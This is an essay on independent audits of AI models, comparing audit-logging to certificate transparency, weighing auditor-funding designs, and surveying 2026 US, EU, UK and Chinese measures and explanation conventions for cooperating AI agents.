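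Certificate authorities complied with logging requirements because browsers could make their certificates worthless. Google's *Certificate Transparency* describes how its Chrome browser tightened the rules gradually. From January 2015, Chrome removed the special status of the most thoroughly vetted certificates if they weren't logged, but it showed visitors no warning. By then, authorities that issued more than 94% of certificates had agreed to take part. Chrome required all certificates issued after April 2018 to be logged, and showed visitors a full-page warning if a site didn't comply. Apple introduced a similar rule in October 2018.

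AI audits could use a similar log. Suppose an unsound model has a 20% chance of passing any one audit. A developer that commissions three audits of it and publishes only the best has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. If auditors had to log each audit before starting it, readers would see that two results were missing. Laurie also proposed logging downloadable software, so that nobody could secretly give one user a different version. A developer could log the hash of every model it deploys for the same reason.

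The comparison fails in one important way, because nobody can recognise a mistaken audit just by reading its log entry, whereas Google immediately recognises a false certificate for its own site. The log would expose hidden or contradictory audits, but someone would still have to repeat the audits to find the mistaken ones.

AI also needs a gatekeeper that, like the browser, rejects anything unlogged. The drug regulator could do this for safety analyses. If it rejected any analysis from a model without a logged audit, pharmaceutical companies would stop buying from developers that refused logged audits. The regulator could start with a small penalty, as Chrome did. For example, it could review those analyses more slowly.

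### Who pays, who licenses and who is liable

Most proposals for AI keep private auditors and change the rules around them. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Who chooses and pays | Who licenses | Who sets criteria | Who bears liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification organisations | Usually the developer | Government | Government sets outcomes, verifiers write standards | Developer, with some protection if certified |
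| Mandatory insurance | Developer buys cover, insurer assesses the risk | Presumably insurance regulators | Insurer, through its terms and prices | Insurer, up to the limit of the cover |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Clearinghouse assigns auditors, industry fees pay them | Clearinghouse, under government oversight | Clearinghouse sets minimum standards for auditors | Main recommendations don't change it |
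| Government testing | Government | No licence needed | Government | Developer, as before |

Independent verification organisations have attracted the most interest from legislators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision, argued for a version called "private governance", and the non-profit Fathom turned that into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it and that fixed rules soon become outdated, whereas competing private verifiers could keep their standards current.

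The Institute for Law & AI's essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers might then compete by being lenient. This seems to have happened in Gujarat, where competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing it. Letting the government revoke a bad verifier's licence may not prevent such leniency. Gujarat's regulator had that power over auditors, but its review of audit reports was mostly a formality.

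Legal protection for certified developers could make the conflict worse. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. Developers who want that protection have good reason to seek the organisation that grants it most easily. The bill failed this session, but LawAI expects similar bills in the future.

LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose an insurer provides $1 billion of cover and estimates a 1% chance each year of having to pay it all, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. If a $1 million audit shows the developer how to halve that chance, the insurer expects to save $5 million, so it has reason to pay for a rigorous audit.

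But the insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. In a disaster that caused $100 billion of damage, it would lose only $1 billion. A flawed liver analysis might cost it nothing if nobody could trace the patients' injuries to A's model. Insurers also have little experience of such claims. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that methods for pricing the failures of AI agents and attributing responsibility for them are still at an early stage.

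The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists is the closest to the Gujarat experiment. A new federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits. The Federation prefers this to relying on federal agencies because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited their independence and the weight given to their expertise. It isn't obvious, though, why a clearinghouse under direct government oversight would escape the same political pressure.

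The bigger weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. In Gujarat the researchers chose the factories, so the most polluting ones couldn't avoid honest auditors by staying out. A developer that expected a bad report could probably decline to join and keep hiring its own assessors. The Federation's four main recommendations also don't mention back-checks, although its call for oversight of audit firms could include them.

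Government testing removes the payment problem, but the government may publish nothing about it. In June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give federal testers early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Its text explicitly rules out interpreting this as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026). Newsday reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. In September, an advocacy group's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. A drug regulator can't use a review without knowing the criteria or the result.

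A combination would probably work better than any of these designs alone. The clearinghouse could assign auditors and arrange back-checks, a law could make participation compulsory, and insurers could use the results to set prices.

### What exists in December 2026

The most prominent American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes problems.

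The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord does say that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor could therefore review controls that it helped design. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real, since nothing in the accord's four layers would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor it could find.

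The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December. Stan lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

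The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls they will assess. The auditors could usefully comment on the draft standards, but this could compromise them if they end up judging their own advice. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The accord also concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the drug regulator might learn nothing about medical judgement from an audit that met it in full.

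The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House in July, would go further. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations that would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The bill succeeded a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered independent verification.

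Connecticut has gone further than any other state with verification organisations. A law it enacted this spring creates a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it, which seems a safer incentive than California's proposed legal shield. Virginia has told a state commission to study the approach. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require an outside audit. New York also has a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act.

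The European Union's AI Act is binding, though its duties take effect in stages. Bengio and colleagues cite its requirements for transparency and human oversight, and the right it gives affected people to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right could help a patient understand a decision about them, but it wasn't designed for a regulator deciding whether to believe a sixty-page analysis. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by committing signatories to independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, but signing is voluntary.

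The UK has concentrated on testing and best practice. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' agreement. A 2025 government roadmap proposed building up the assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and later adding formal certification.

| Measure | Is it voluntary for developers? |
|---|---|
| White House accord and its deadlines | Yes |
| Federal early-access testing | Yes |
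| Connecticut's verification pilot | Certification appears to be optional |
| California's SB 53 | No, but no outside audit required |
| EU AI Act | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, to sign |
| UK testing and assurance standards | Yes |

### Conventions for agents that explain themselves

Even a compulsory audit wouldn't settle what A's model should send B's assistant along with a conclusion. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting Singapore organised in May 2026, addresses this briefly. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

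Legibility is one of ten principles in a companion report on AI agents. Under this principle, developers should show an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that users and affected outsiders can understand. The report also recommends cross-industry conventions for how agents sharing a task explain their actions to one another. B's assistant could use such conventions, but the report doesn't specify what they should be.

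It does describe some possible starting points. One, the Minimal Explanation Packet, combines a summary of the agent's plan, a record of each tool's inputs and outputs, and indicators of whether the agent followed its rules. Another is an effort by OpenTelemetry, a project that develops standards for monitoring software, to describe agents' actions in the same terms whichever company built the agents.

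For the liver analysis, such a packet might include the plan to compare enzyme levels between groups, each statistical command with its output, and confirmation that the model gave a reason for every patient it excluded. B's assistant could rerun the commands, but it couldn't check the plan summary the same way, because A's model wrote it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning isn't always faithful. A useful convention would therefore separate what software recorded automatically from what the model wrote about itself, and have the software sign its part.

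Certificate transparency's designers put the signed timestamp inside the certificate because new server software would have taken many years to spread. A standard for explanations would probably also spread faster if it used the protocols agents already use to exchange messages. Bengio and colleagues name two of these, the Model Context Protocol and Agent-to-Agent communication, and say that how such protocols handle governance is becoming as important as their technical design.

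### Whether Chinese developers fall under a shared scheme

Staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, so Chinese and American companies have at least discussed the same principles. But the document describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and it doesn't bind anyone.

China has parallel measures. A framework from the national standards committee TC260 calls for continually making AI systems' reasoning and outputs easier to explain. In February, China's AI Industry Development Alliance published commitments by major developers to show users the full chain of an agent's actions and to flag critical operations. These measures overlap with the Singapore principles, but they are promises about what users see and don't give a foreign regulator or a rival's model any right to check.

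No Chinese company signed the White House accord. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a shared binding scheme, because it applies to any developer that puts a system on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It can't require much of a developer that stays out of that market.

Gatekeepers can enforce rules beyond the reach of national laws. Browsers applied the same logging rules to certificate authorities everywhere, and they stopped trusting the Chinese authority WoSign after the logs showed that it had backdated certificates, as they did with Symantec. The drug regulator could likewise require a logged audit for every safety analysis, whether the model was developed in the United States or China. If the weights were public, as those of many Chinese models are, the pharmaceutical company could arrange the audit without the developer's help, though the regulator should still choose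 the auditor.
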